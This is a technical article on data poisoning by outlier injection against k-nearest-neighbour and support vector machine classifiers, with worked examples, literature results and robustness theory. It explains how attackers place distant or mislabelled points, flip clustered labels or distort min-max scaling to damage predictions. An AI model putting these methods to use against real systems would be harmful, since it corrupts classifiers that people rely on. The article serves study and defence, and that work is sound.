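# Outlier injection against k-nearest-neighbour and support vector machine classifiers

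## How the two classifiers use training points, and what an attacker can add

Outlier injection is a form of data poisoning, an attack on a machine learning system through the examples it learns from. The attacker adds training points that lie away from the clean data of the class they are labelled with. The targets are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes, such as email into spam and legitimate mail. A classifier learns from training data, a list of examples that each have a label giving their class and some numbers describing them, called features. With two features, every example is a point on a plane, and the classifier divides the plane into regions, one or more for each class. The added points harm the classifier by moving the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes.

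k-nearest neighbours (kNN) and the support vector machine (SVM) are two classic classifiers that draw this boundary in very different ways, and findings about kNN in particular seem to conflict. Paracha, Arshad and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-Oriented Poisoning Attack*, corrupted the training data of six kinds of classifier and found kNN among the two worst affected. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, proved that kNN can keep its predictions however an attacker corrupts a limited number of training points. How both can be true depends on what each classifier does with a training point, and on which points the attacker controls.

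### k-nearest neighbours

kNN fits no formula to its data. It stores the training points, and scikit-learn's *Nearest Neighbors*, a documentation page of the widely used Python library, accordingly classes it as non-generalizing learning. To classify a new input, kNN finds the k stored points closest to it and predicts the label that most of them carry. The user picks k. In scikit-learn's *KNeighborsClassifier* the default is 5 and every neighbour has one equal vote, though the user can instead weight each vote by the inverse of its distance, so that closer neighbours count for more. A close relative, radius neighbours (rNN), takes the same vote among all training points within a fixed distance r, however many or few those are.

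The vote gap is the number of votes for the winning label minus the number for the runner-up. If four of an email's five nearest neighbours are spam and one is legitimate, the prediction is spam and the gap is 3. When several training points are exactly the same distance from an input, kNN usually picks among them at random. Jia and colleagues replace the random choice with a fixed ranking of the training points, because a guarantee about a prediction is hard to state when the prediction depends on chance.

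### The support vector machine

An SVM does fit a formula, which in its simplest form is f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each feature and b is an offset. It separates two classes, coded as y = +1 and y = −1, by predicting the positive class where f(x) is zero or more and the negative class elsewhere. The decision boundary is therefore a straight line, or a flat surface when there are more than two features. Many such boundaries may separate the same two groups of points, and the SVM uses the one with the widest margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. The usual reason for using the widest margin, given by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, is that a wide margin generally reduces error on new data.

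Real classes often overlap, and then no line separates them. The SVM therefore allows errors at a price, and chooses w and b to make this sum as small as possible:

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

The first term penalises large weights. The lines f(x) = +1 and f(x) = −1 mark the edges of the margin and lie 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so small weights mean a wide margin. The second term adds up the hinge loss of every training point. A point on its correct side, at or beyond the edge of the margin, has y f(x) of at least 1 and a loss of zero. A point with y f(x) = 0.4 is on the correct side but inside the margin, and has a loss of 0.6. The loss grows without limit as a point moves further onto the wrong side. It is 4 at y f(x) = −3 and 51 at y f(x) = −50.

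C sets the relative weight of the two terms. A low C gives a smooth boundary that tolerates some errors, while a high C pushes the SVM to fit every training label, including any false ones. scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* gives 1 as the default and advises a lower value for noisy data. According to the same page, the library's faster linear version, LinearSVC, uses the square of the hinge loss. This matters when comparing experiments because the squared loss penalises a badly misplaced point far more heavily.

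The SVM's weight vector is a sum over the training points, w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, in which the coefficient αᵢ, between 0 and C, determines how much each point contributes. Points beyond the margin on their correct side have a coefficient of zero, so deleting them would not move the boundary. Points that violate the margin have a coefficient of C, and points exactly on its edge generally have one between 0 and C. The points with non-zero coefficients are called support vectors, and they alone determine the boundary. Biggio, Corona and colleagues use the term only for points exactly on the edge, and call the violators error vectors. In kNN, by contrast, any stored point can decide a prediction, but only for inputs that have it among their k nearest neighbours.

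An SVM can also draw curved boundaries. It does so by replacing the product of two points with a kernel, a function K that measures their similarity, so that

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

The linear kernel is the product xᵢ·x and gives the straight boundary. Its value has no upper limit, since moving a training point ten times further from the origin in the same direction makes the product ten times larger. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²). It equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. With γ = 1, it is about 0.37 at a distance of 1 and about 0.0001 at a distance of 3. A kernel whose values cannot exceed a fixed number, like this one, is called bounded.

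### Three manipulations that share a name

Researchers use the word "outlier" for three different attacks. In the most literal one, the attacker adds a point far from the clean data of every class. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) explains why attackers searching for damaging points tend to find them there. An attacker with few points wants each to have the greatest effect, and if nothing limits the feature values, most of the best positions can be expected to be outliers. In the paper's example, which used two features and a linear classifier, the attacker had to keep each feature between −4 and 4. The single optimised point ended up on the edge of the allowed square and still moved the decision boundary significantly.

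An attacker can also add a point among the data of one class and give it the other class's label. A check that looked only at the features would let the point through, because its position is not unusual. It is an outlier only relative to the class it is labelled as. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) start their search for harmful points from such an example, a copy of a clean point with its label flipped. Outlier injection covers both attacks, because in both the new point lies away from the clean data of its labelled class.

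Instead of adding points, an attacker can change the labels of extreme points already in the training set. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes an early version called "farfirst", in which the attacker trains an SVM on the correct labels and then flips the labels of the points furthest from its margin. Paracha and colleagues extend the idea to data with more than two classes. They train a stand-in model for each kind of classifier, measure how far every training point lies from the decision boundaries, and relabel the furthest ones, up to a quarter of the data. "Extreme" in these attacks means far from the boundary, so an extreme point can still be close to many others in a well-separated class.

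A relabelled point looks much like one added inside the wrong class. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) observes that many relabelled points end up far from the genuine points with the same label. However, relabelling also removes a correct example for each false one it creates, whereas adding a point leaves every correct example in place. Relabelling need not involve outliers either. In *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (2023), the attacker may flip up to m labels anywhere in the data and aims to make kNN misclassify as many points as possible.

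### What the attacker can do

An attacker can poison a training set in three basic ways: adding points, modifying existing ones or removing them. Jia and colleagues allow all three and measure an attack by the smallest number of changes that turns the clean set into the poisoned one. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) considers an attacker who replaces existing points with arbitrary new ones. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, allow only additions. They argue that because companies constantly collect product reviews, user feedback and insurance claims, an attacker may need only a user account to add points, but would have to break into the system to change stored data. Attackers can also add points to the data of security firms, which gather malware samples from public repositories and from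 honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract attacks.

The distinction between adding and modifying training points is less clear when a data set is a list of web addresses. *SAGE* (2026) describes earlier work showing that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale data set by buying expired domains that it indexed. The attacker would have changed the content at addresses already on the list.

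An attacker who can submit a training point cannot always choose its label. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of malware platforms that accept files from anyone but take their labels from antivirus tools or other outside methods, so an attacker cannot declare a harmful file harmless. Attackers can often still control the label indirectly. Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, describe an attack on spam filters in which the attacker uses a blacklisted address to send messages that read like legitimate mail. The filter marks them as spam because of the address, which adds points to the training set that sit among the legitimate mail but carry the spam label.

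Feature values are also limited. A pixel cannot be brighter than the maximum, and Biggio, Corona and colleagues keep every feature of each added point between a lower and an upper bound. How distant an added point can be therefore depends on the application and on whether anyone checks the range of incoming values.

### Aims and knowledge

Some attackers want to lower a classifier's accuracy on all inputs, which Steinhardt and colleagues compare to a denial-of-service attack because it makes the whole system useless. Others want one particular input misclassified, such as a malicious file accepted as safe, and would rather the system otherwise worked as normal. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) calls the first aim indiscriminate and the second targeted. It treats backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger that the attacker later adds to inputs, as a separate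 category. Test accuracy can stay almost unchanged while an attacker succeeds completely against one chosen prediction, so indiscriminate and targeted attacks need different measurements, and a result about one does not settle the other.

Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows the training data, the type of model and its settings, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about them. The attack by Paracha and colleagues falls in between, because the attacker has the data set but not the target model's settings. Analysts often assume full knowledge, though few real attackers have it. Steinhardt and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that security should not depend on secrecy. Assuming full knowledge also gives the worst case. Partial knowledge can still be a good substitute for full knowledge. For example, an attacker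 who cannot see a network's training data may be able to record similar traffic, train a surrogate model on it, and design the poisoned points against that model.

### Counting the poisoned points

The poisoning fraction is the share of training points that are corrupted. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) divides the number of added points by the size of the whole training set, including the added points. Steinhardt and colleagues divide by the number of clean points alone. If the first fraction is p and the second is ε, then p = ε/(1 + ε). The difference is small for small attacks but grows with the number of added points. Adding 3% of the clean set gives 2.9% of the whole, while adding 30% gives 23%. According to Ramirez and colleagues, attackers are usually limited to less than 30% of the total data. The distinction doesn't arise for relabelling,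 which leaves the size of the training set unchanged.

### A data set of twenty points

The effect of one added point on each classifier can be worked out by hand on a very small data set. The set has one feature, x, with ten points labelled positive at x = +1 and ten labelled negative at x = −1.

An attacker could add a negative outlier at x = +30, far from all the data, or at x = +1, inside the positive class. Either way, the poisoning fraction is 5% of the clean set, or about 4.8% of the whole set. The attacker could instead relabel one of the ten points at +1, leaving nine positive and eleven negative points, and the fraction would be 5% by either measure. No relabelled point in this set can be extreme, however, because all ten members of each class share one position.

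## How far one added point reaches in k-nearest neighbours

Whether an added point gets a vote on an input depends on how close the input's existing neighbours are. Take an input x, and let d_k(x) be the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour before the attack. Leaving ties aside, a new point z joins the vote on x only if

‖x − z‖ < d_k(x)

An added point that becomes one of a query's k nearest neighbours adds one vote for its own label and removes the vote of the old k-th neighbour. If the new point has the runner-up label and the old neighbour had the winning label, the gap between the two vote counts shrinks by 2. If both points have the same label, the counts don't change. Jia and colleagues base their guarantee for kNN on the fact that each corrupted point can change at most one of the k neighbours.

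Exactly k of the n training points vote on each input, so the average point votes on a fraction k/n of all inputs. For 1,000 training points and k = 5, that is 0.5% of inputs. With a larger k, the average point votes on more inputs but has a smaller share of the vote on each.

### The region a point captures when k = 1

With k = 1, a stored point alone decides the label of every input that is closer to it than to any other stored point. This region is the point's Voronoi cell, and its boundaries lie halfway between the point and the points around it. An added point changes predictions only in the part of its cell where the clean classifier predicted a different label.

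If the added point is far from all the data, the boundaries of its cell are far from the data too. An outlier 100 units from the nearest clean point captures only inputs that are more than 50 units from that clean point. The cell may extend infinitely away from the data, but test inputs normally resemble the training data, so hardly any fall inside it.

A point added at the thin edge of a class is the nearest neighbour of far more test inputs than one in the empty space beyond it, but on average no more than one in the crowded centre. *Asymptotic Properties of Random Voronoi Cells with Arbitrary Underlying Density* (Gibbs and Chen, 2018) shows that when n is large, the cell of a fixed point among n random ones behaves as if the points around it were scattered evenly at the local density. Where the data are ten times sparser, the cell is therefore about ten times larger in volume, but test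 inputs are also ten times rarer there. *On the measure of Voronoi cells* (Devroye, Györfi and colleagues, 2015) proves that the two effects cancel out. As n grows, the expected share of the data inside the cell approaches 1/n at almost every position where data occur.

An attacker who can see the training data can beat this average by adding a point in an unusually wide gap between the stored points. The possible gain depends on the number of features. The standard deviation of a cell's share is about 71% of the mean with one feature, 53% with two and 42% with three, and the results of Devroye and colleagues imply that this ratio falls towards zero as more features are added.

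The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the effect of many added points on 1-NN. If an attacker adds wrongly labelled points with the same distribution as the clean data, the share of inputs whose nearest neighbour is an added point is about equal to the poisoning fraction, meaning the added points' share of all stored points. If that fraction is 5% and the classes are well separated, about 5% of predictions are wrong.

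### The twenty-point set under attack

In the set with ten positive points at +1 and ten negative points at −1, both 1-NN and 3-NN predict positive above 0 and negative below it. The table shows how several attacks change these predictions.

| Added points | Change to 1-NN | Change to 3-NN |
|---|---|---|
| One positive at −21 | Inputs below −11 become positive | None |
| One negative at +30 | Inputs above 15.5 become negative | None |
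| Two positives at −21 | Inputs below −11 become positive | Inputs below −11 become positive |
| One positive at −0.8 | Inputs from −0.9 to 0 become positive | None |
| Two positives at −0.8 | Inputs from −0.9 to 0 become positive | Inputs from −0.9 to 0 become positive |

Under 1-NN, every input below −11 gets the label of the added point at −21, because −11 is halfway between that point and the negative points at −1. No clean data lie below −11, so test accuracy stays the same. Under 3-NN, the added point still votes on those inputs, but the other two neighbours are negative and outvote it.

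Two positive points placed exactly on an input at −0.8 change the 3-NN prediction there to positive, by two votes to one. They also move the decision boundary from 0 to −0.9, almost up to the negative class. At −21, the same two points would have the same number of votes, but only over inputs that are unlikely to occur. Added points therefore do the most damage to kNN when they are close to the inputs that the attacker wants misclassified.

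Ties can increase the effect of a single point. Suppose the attacker adds a negative point at +1, the same location as the ten positive points. All eleven are equally close to any positive input, so 1-NN with random tie-breaking picks the false label one time in eleven. If 1-NN instead breaks ties by a fixed order that puts the new point first, it predicts negative everywhere. Under 3-NN the new point makes no difference.

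### An indirect route through feature scaling

An outlier too far away to win any vote can still ruin kNN by distorting how the data are rescaled. Features with large values dominate the distances kNN relies on. In the wine data set used in scikit-learn's *Importance of Feature Scaling*, proline reaches about 1,000 and hue only 10, so proline almost alone determines which wines count as neighbours. Users therefore often rescale their features first. One common method, min-max scaling, replaces each value x with (x − min)/(max − min), so that the feature's smallest value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1.

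The attacker can set the minimum and maximum if the user takes them from contaminated data. Suppose the twenty points have a second feature that varies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the class. On clean data, min-max scaling puts the negative class at 0 and the positive class at 1 on the first feature. Each test input is then at most 1 away from every point of its own class and at least 1 away from every point of the other class, so 3-NN classifies it correctly.

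Now the attacker adds one point with the value 1000 in the first feature, which increases that feature's range from 2 to 1001. Scaling squeezes the clean values into the lowest 0.2% of the new range, so the two classes are only 0.002 apart. The second feature still varies between 0 and 1, so it almost entirely determines which points are neighbours, and the predictions become little better than guesses.

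The added point rarely votes, because after scaling it is about 1 away from all the clean data. Its label therefore doesn't matter, so an attacker who cannot choose labels can do the same damage. A larger k does not help, because the extra neighbours are just as uninformative. The limit of one changed voter per added point also does not hold, because it assumes that adding a point does not change the distances between the other points.

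Naturally occurring outliers have the same effect. RV, Lemaitre and Unterthiner, in *Compare the effect of different scalers on data with outliers*, use Californian housing data in which average occupancy is below 6 for most blocks but above 1,200 for a few. Min-max scaling compresses the occupancy values of the ordinary blocks into the range from 0 to 0.005. Standardisation, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, also compresses occupancy, putting most blocks between −0.2 and 0.2, compared with −2 to 4 for income.

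Under standardisation, an outlier has less effect in a larger data set. One value of 1000 raises the standard deviation of the first feature from 1 to about 213 with twenty clean points, but only to about 10 with 10,000. Under min-max scaling, the number of clean points makes no difference. Percentile scaling resists the attack much better, because a few extreme values barely move the percentiles. Checking the range of incoming values also protects much better, because the attack depends on a value far outside the normal range.

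### The cost of a larger k

When k is odd and all of an input's neighbours belong to the correct class, the attacker needs (k + 1)/2 added points to flip the prediction. That is two points for k = 3 and eleven for k = 21. A larger k therefore makes the attack harder, but it also brings in neighbours from further away. Near the decision boundary, many of these belong to the other class, so the classifier loses fine details of the boundary. It can also become unable to predict a small class. In a two-class problem, a class with ten training points can never win a vote once k is 21 or more.

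A large k can make a relabelling attack easier. With k = 19, every input below 0 in the twenty-point set receives ten negative votes and nine positive ones. If the attacker relabels a single negative point, the count becomes nine negative to ten positive, and kNN predicts positive everywhere. With k = 3, the same relabelling changes nothing. Adding one positive point is harmless at k = 19, because for inputs below 0 it can only replace another positive vote.

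Inverse-distance weighting lets one well-placed point outweigh several others. In 3-NN, with an input at −0.8 and one added positive point at −0.79, the added point is 0.01 away and has a weight of 100, while the two negative neighbours at −1 have a weight of 5 each. One added point is therefore enough to make the prediction positive, whereas equal votes required two. Under 3-NN, weighting also means that the outlier at −21 determines the label of every input between −41 and about −14.3, though this range is still far from any clean data.

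### Many features and hubs

The average reach of 1/n for 1-NN applies to very large data sets with a fixed number of features, and data sets with many features can be far from that limit. Devroye and colleagues show that the diameter of a cell shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where d is the number of features. Halving the diameter takes four times as much data with two features and about a thousand times as much with ten.

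In data with many features, some points can also reach much further than others. *scikit-hubness* (2019), which presents software for measuring and reducing this effect, describes hubs, which are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many other points, and antihubs, which are never among another point's nearest neighbours. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) tests whether an attacker can plant a hub in systems that convert images and text captions into long lists of numbers, then search for the image closest to a caption. One image, altered using 100 random captions, became the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions, whereas the most common natural hub was the top result for only 102.

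These systems have no classes or votes, but they find the top result the same way 1-NN finds the nearest neighbour. A planted hub with a false label could therefore make a 1-NN classifier misclassify most inputs. The average of 1/n assumes that inputs and stored points come from the same distribution, which captions and images do not, so the experiment doesn't contradict it. A typical kNN classifier compares inputs with stored examples of the same kind, so an attacker may have much less room to plant a hub. Where hubs are possible, k matters a great deal, because a single hub gets only one of the k votes on each input, however many inputs it reaches.

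### Random label noise

Most of the theory on kNN and false labels assumes that errors happen at random. The simplest case is symmetric noise, in which each training label has the same probability τ of being wrong, whatever its class. If all the neighbours of an input truly belong to one class and τ is 30%, each neighbour has a 70% chance of voting correctly. 1-NN is then wrong 30% of the time, 5-NN about 16% and 25-NN less than 2%.

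Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016) proved this in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels*. Under symmetric noise with τ below one half, the error of kNN approaches the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve on the problem, as the data set grows. This requires k to grow too, but to become an ever smaller fraction of n. A classifier whose error approaches the Bayes error in this way is called consistent. 1-NN is not consistent, because its error approaches τ as the data set grows, even when the classes are perfectly separable.

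Gao and colleagues flipped 40% of the training labels in each class. Ordinary kNN still classified 91.5% of test examples correctly on a data set of 9,298 handwritten digits divided into two groups, but only 70.0% on a heart disease data set of 270 examples. Small data sets limit how large k can be, because the neighbours soon become too distant as k grows.

Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, put numbers on this trade-off. For data with at least five features that meet certain smoothness conditions, the error of kNN exceeds the Bayes error by approximately

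B₁ / (k(1 − 2τ)²) + B₂ (k/n)^(4/d)

where B₁ and B₂ depend on the data but not on the noise. The first term comes from chance in a vote among few neighbours and falls as k grows. The second comes from using distant neighbours and rises with k. Symmetric noise increases only the first term, by a factor of 6.25 when τ is 30%. The best response is a larger k. With five features, k should be about 2.8 times as large as for clean labels, and the excess error is then about 2.3 times as large. Cannings and colleagues also show that some kinds of noise help kNN, by making the labels of ambiguous points agree more often with the best prediction.

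The picture changes when one class has more label errors than the other. Let η be the probability that an input truly belongs to the positive class. If a fraction p₀ of negative labels and p₁ of positive labels are wrong, the probability of a positive label in the training data is

(1 − p₀ − p₁)η + p₀

If positive and negative labels are flipped at the same rate, below one half, a training label is more likely to be positive than negative exactly when η, the true probability of the positive class, is above one half. With unequal rates, the two probabilities may fall on opposite sides of one half. Reeve and Kabán (2019), in *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise*, construct an example in which p₀ = 10% of negative labels and p₁ = 30% of positive labels are flipped. For a third of all inputs, η is about 0.58, so positive is the better prediction. The probability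 of a positive training label there is only 0.45, so kNN learns to predict negative however much data it has. This lowers accuracy by about 5.6 percentage points. At these noise rates, kNN still learns the correct prediction for inputs whose class is certain, and a version of kNN that estimates and corrects for the noise also avoids the error. Reeve and Kabán prove that any classifier that is consistent on the noisy labels fails in the same way as standard kNN.

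### Why chosen errors do more damage

An attacker can break the central assumption of these theorems. Cannings and colleagues allow the rate of label errors to vary from place to place, but the rates for the two classes must add up to less than 100% at almost every position away from the ideal boundary. An attacker who chooses which labels to corrupt can make nearly all the labels in one small region false while keeping the overall rate of label errors tiny. Collecting more data does not help if the attacker keeps corrupting the same region at the same rate.

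In a training set of 10,000 points, 100 false labels amount to a poisoning fraction of 1%. If k = 5 and all the neighbours of a typical input truly belong to the correct class, three of the five must have false labels to flip the prediction. When the false labels fall at random, this happens for about one input in 100,000. If the attacker instead flips the labels of 100 points in one compact cluster, nearly every input that falls in the cluster is misclassified, which is about 1% of all inputs and roughly a thousand times as many as with random flips.

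This damage has a ceiling as long as the flipped points have an average reach. Each votes on 0.05% of inputs, so together they supply false votes equal to 5% of the number of inputs. Each flipped prediction requires at least three of these votes, so the attacker can flip at most about 1.7% of predictions. For any odd k, the ceiling is 2k/(k + 1) times the poisoning fraction, which is always less than double that fraction. The ceiling rises if the attacker can use hubs or if many inputs start with a small vote gap. An attacker targeting only one input needs just three false labels next to it, however large the data set is.

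Because each label affects only nearby inputs, an attacker can also search for the best flips one region at a time. The algorithm in *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* first divides the data randomly into clusters so that most points share a cluster with all of their k nearest neighbours. It then tries every possible set of flips within each cluster and computes how to divide the allowed flips among the clusters. The expected number of misclassified points falls short of the true maximum by at most εn, where the attacker chooses ε. The running time grows linearly with n but doubly exponentially with the number of features and with k/ε, so the algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest.

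## Why one distant point can move a support vector machine's boundary

An outlier far from all the data is rarely among the nearest neighbours that vote in kNN, but it can affect every prediction of a linear SVM, which applies a single weight vector w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ to all inputs. No coefficient αᵢ can exceed C, so an added point z contributes at most C‖z‖ to w. This limit grows in proportion to the point's distance from the origin, so a linear kernel does not bound the contribution of a single point.

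Adding a point also changes the coefficients of the other points, but without an intercept (the offset b) the total change in w has the same limit. The penalty ½‖w‖² makes the objective curve upwards at a fixed rate everywhere, and one extra loss term with a slope of at most C‖z‖ can then shift the minimum by at most C‖z‖. The same argument works for any kernel. It limits the change in the score f(x) of an input x to

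C √(K(z, z) K(x, x))

With a linear kernel, this limit is C‖z‖‖x‖. With an RBF kernel, K(z, z) is 1 for every point, so the limit is C wherever the attacker puts the new point.

### The twenty-point set with a linear kernel

Take a linear SVM with C = 1 and no intercept, so that f(x) = wx, and train it on the ten positive points at +1 and the ten negative points at −1. Every clean point has y f(x) = w, and the objective is

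½w² + 20 max(0, 1 − w)

The objective's derivative is w − 20 when w < 1 and w when w > 1. The objective therefore falls until w reaches 1 and rises afterwards, so the solution is w = 1.

Now the attacker adds one positive point at −R. Its score is −Rw and its loss is max(0, 1 + Rw), which has a derivative of R as long as w is above −1/R. Between −1/R and 1, the derivative of the whole objective becomes

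w − 20 + R

For R up to 19, the derivative is negative until w = 1, and the solution stays at 1. Between R = 19 and R = 20, the derivative is zero at w = 20 − R, so the weight falls from 1 to 0 as R increases. Just above R = 20, the same formula gives a negative weight. From about R = 20.05, the solution is w = −1/R. When w is below −1/R, the added point has no loss and the derivative is again w − 20, which is negative.

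| Distance R of the added point | Weight w | Clean points misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 19 | 1 | 0 |
| 19.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 20.04 | −0.04 | 20 |
| 21 | −0.048 | 20 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 20 |

At R = 20, every score is zero, which counts as positive, so the SVM misclassifies only the ten negative points. When R is greater than 20, it misclassifies every clean point. The same point at −21 caused no errors on the clean points under 1-NN or 3-NN.

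The boundary does not move before R = 19 because the clean points' coefficients have room to grow. Without the outlier, these twenty coefficients add up to 1, although each could be as large as 1. The outlier violates the margin and has a coefficient of 1, so it contributes −R to the weight. The clean coefficients rise to compensate, but at R = 19 they all reach their cap and cannot offset any further movement of the outlier.

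SVM training minimises a total that includes the loss from every point, so one very large error can outweigh many small ones. With the outlier at −100, keeping w = 1 would give a total of 101.5, nearly all of it from the outlier. Reversing the weight to −0.01 misclassifies all 20 clean points, but only slightly, so each has a loss of 1.01 and the total falls to about 20.2.

With one feature and no intercept, the derivative of the objective at w = 0 gives the direction of the boundary. This derivative is −C Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so the solution has the same sign as Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. The clean points contribute 20 to this sum and the outlier contributes −R, so the direction reverses when R exceeds 20. As with an average, a single extreme term can change the sum by any amount. With the squared hinge loss, the direction reverses at the same distance because the derivative at zero only doubles, but the weight shrinks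 much earlier, from 0.98 on clean data to 0.08 at R = 10.

The sum also shows that fewer outliers are needed when they are farther away. If m added points lie at −R and there are n clean points at ±1, the SVM reverses once mR exceeds n. With 10,000 clean points, a single outlier would have to be more than 10,000 units away, while 100 outliers, equal to 1% of the clean set, would only have to be more than 100 units away.

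A positive point added at −1, in the middle of the negative class, corresponds to R = 1 and changes nothing. It would take twenty such points to reduce the weight to zero.

### Why an RBF kernel limits a distant point

An RBF kernel makes each point's contribution local as well as bounded. With γ = 1 and no intercept, the clean solution for the twenty points is approximately

f(x) = 1.02 [exp(−(x − 1)²) − exp(−(x + 1)²)]

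A positive point added at −21 gets a coefficient of 1 and adds exp(−(x + 21)²) to this score. At the negative class, it adds only about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. The decision boundary at 0 doesn't move, and the SVM still classifies all twenty points correctly. Inputs below −11 become positive, as they did under 1-NN, because when no training points are nearby, the closest one has by far the largest kernel value.

*Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization* (2007) shows the same contrast in regression, where the model predicts a number. The data were 101 points scattered around a straight line, with x between −5 and 5. Adding up to three identical points at x = 100, far below the line, changed the linear fit greatly, while the RBF predictions stayed stable. According to the paper, a single point can still strongly affect an RBF model's predictions where there are few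 or no training data. As with 1-NN, this matters mainly if the attacker can also choose the input the system will later classify.

The RBF kernel offers no comparable advantage against false labels inside a class. In the twenty-point set, adding ten positive points at −1 makes the RBF SVM predict positive there, whereas the linear SVM without an intercept still predicts negative after nineteen are added. The linear SVM uses a single weight for both locations, so the positive points at +1 help keep its prediction at −1 negative. The RBF SVM treats the two locations almost independently.

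Tests on real data support this. Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2017), in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machines*, changed randomly chosen positive labels to negative. On a breast cancer data set, when 15% of the training points had false labels, the test error of a standard SVM rose from 3.3% with clean labels to 14.8% with a linear kernel and 15.0% with an RBF kernel. With 10% false labels, the error was 7.6% with the linear kernel and 3.8% with the RBF kernel. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do serious damage to an RBF SVM too.

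### The influence function

Statisticians have two standard ways to describe how much bad data can change an estimate. The influence function measures the effect of an infinitesimal contamination. Let P be the distribution of the clean data and T(P) the classifier trained on it. Replace a small share ε of P with copies of one point z, and compare the change in the classifier with ε:

IF(z) = limit, as ε → 0, of [T((1 − ε)P + εΔ_z) − T(P)] / ε

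Here Δ_z is the distribution that puts all its weight on z. If the influence function is bounded, the rate of change stays within a fixed limit for every position and label of z.

For smooth losses the influence function has an explicit formula. The part that depends on the added point z = (x, y) is

−L′(y, f(x)) S⁻¹Φ(x)

L′ is the slope of the loss at the added point, and Φ(x) is that point mapped into the space where the kernel is a dot product. S depends only on the clean data and the strength of the penalty, so the attacker's point does not affect it. The length of Φ(x) is √K(x, x), which equals ‖x‖ for a linear kernel and 1 for an RBF kernel. The influence function is therefore bounded if the slope of the loss and the kernel are both bounded. With a linear kernel, the product L′Φ(x) can grow without limit as a misclassified point moves farther away.

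Christmann and Steinwart (2004), in *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition*, established conditions of this kind for classifiers, including the SVM. *Quantitative Robustness of Localized Support Vector Machines* (2019) gives the limit as 2‖k‖∞|L|₁/λ, where ‖k‖∞ is the largest value of √K(x, x) and |L|₁ is the steepest slope of the loss. The SVM minimises the average loss plus a penalty λ‖f‖², where λ = 1/(2nC). For an RBF kernel and a loss with a slope of at most 1, the limit is 2/λ.

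The hinge loss has no derivative at the edge of the margin, so the explicit formula doesn't apply to it directly. *Support Vector Machines for Additive Models* (2010) covers such losses with an influence function based on a weaker kind of derivative. Its robustness results again require a bounded kernel.

One point can do serious damage even when the influence function is small. Suppose the attacker's point at −R has a small weight δ, instead of 1, in the twenty-point objective. Just below w = 1, the derivative is then −19 + δR, and the solution stays at 1 until δ reaches 19/R. An infinitesimal weight is always below that threshold, so the influence function is zero for every R, even though a point at −21 with weight 1 reverses the classifier.

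### The breakdown point

The breakdown point applies to larger contamination. It is usually defined as the smallest share of corrupted data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014), in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, define it as the largest share at which the estimate stays within some limit. The two definitions differ by one data point. The attacker replaces existing points, so the size of the data set does not change. Under the paper's definition, an average has a breakdown point of zero because one extreme value can move it anywhere. The median withstands the replacement of just under half of the data.

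This definition misses the problem when applied to the length of an SVM's weight vector. Setting w and b to zero gives every point a loss of 1, so the objective equals Cn. The solution's objective can't be higher than that, so ‖w‖ never exceeds √(2Cn), whatever the attacker does. In the twenty-point set, the outlier does harm by giving the weight the wrong sign, and the weight even becomes smaller as the outlier moves away.

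In *Assessing Robustness of Classification Using an Angular Breakdown Point*, Zhao, Yu and Liu (2018) define the angular breakdown point as the smallest share of outliers that can turn a classifier's weight vector by at least 90 degrees from its correct direction. They prove that this share is 1/n for a linear classifier with the hinge loss, so one of the n training points is enough. The result also covers logistic regression and other classifiers whose loss grows without limit.

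The proof considers the limit as the outlier moves towards infinity. Any weight vector that puts the outlier on the wrong side then has infinite loss, so the SVM must classify it according to its label. The attacker does best by placing the outlier directly opposite the correct weight vector and labelling it positive. Every weight vector that matches this label is at least 90 degrees from the correct one.

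With more than one feature, an outlier can rotate the boundary instead of reversing it. Zhao and colleagues generated 100 points for each class, centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and replaced one positive point with an outlier near (−240, 0). The resulting SVM boundary was almost perpendicular to the correct one, and the error rate was 44.5%, compared with about 16% for the best possible classifier. Only the first feature distinguishes the classes. The other 199 points contribute about 199 to Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ along that feature, so an outlier at −240 makes the sum negative.

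The value of 1/n applies when the attacker can choose any feature values. It does not measure how much damage one point can do when those values are limited to a fixed range, where the number of clean points matters again.

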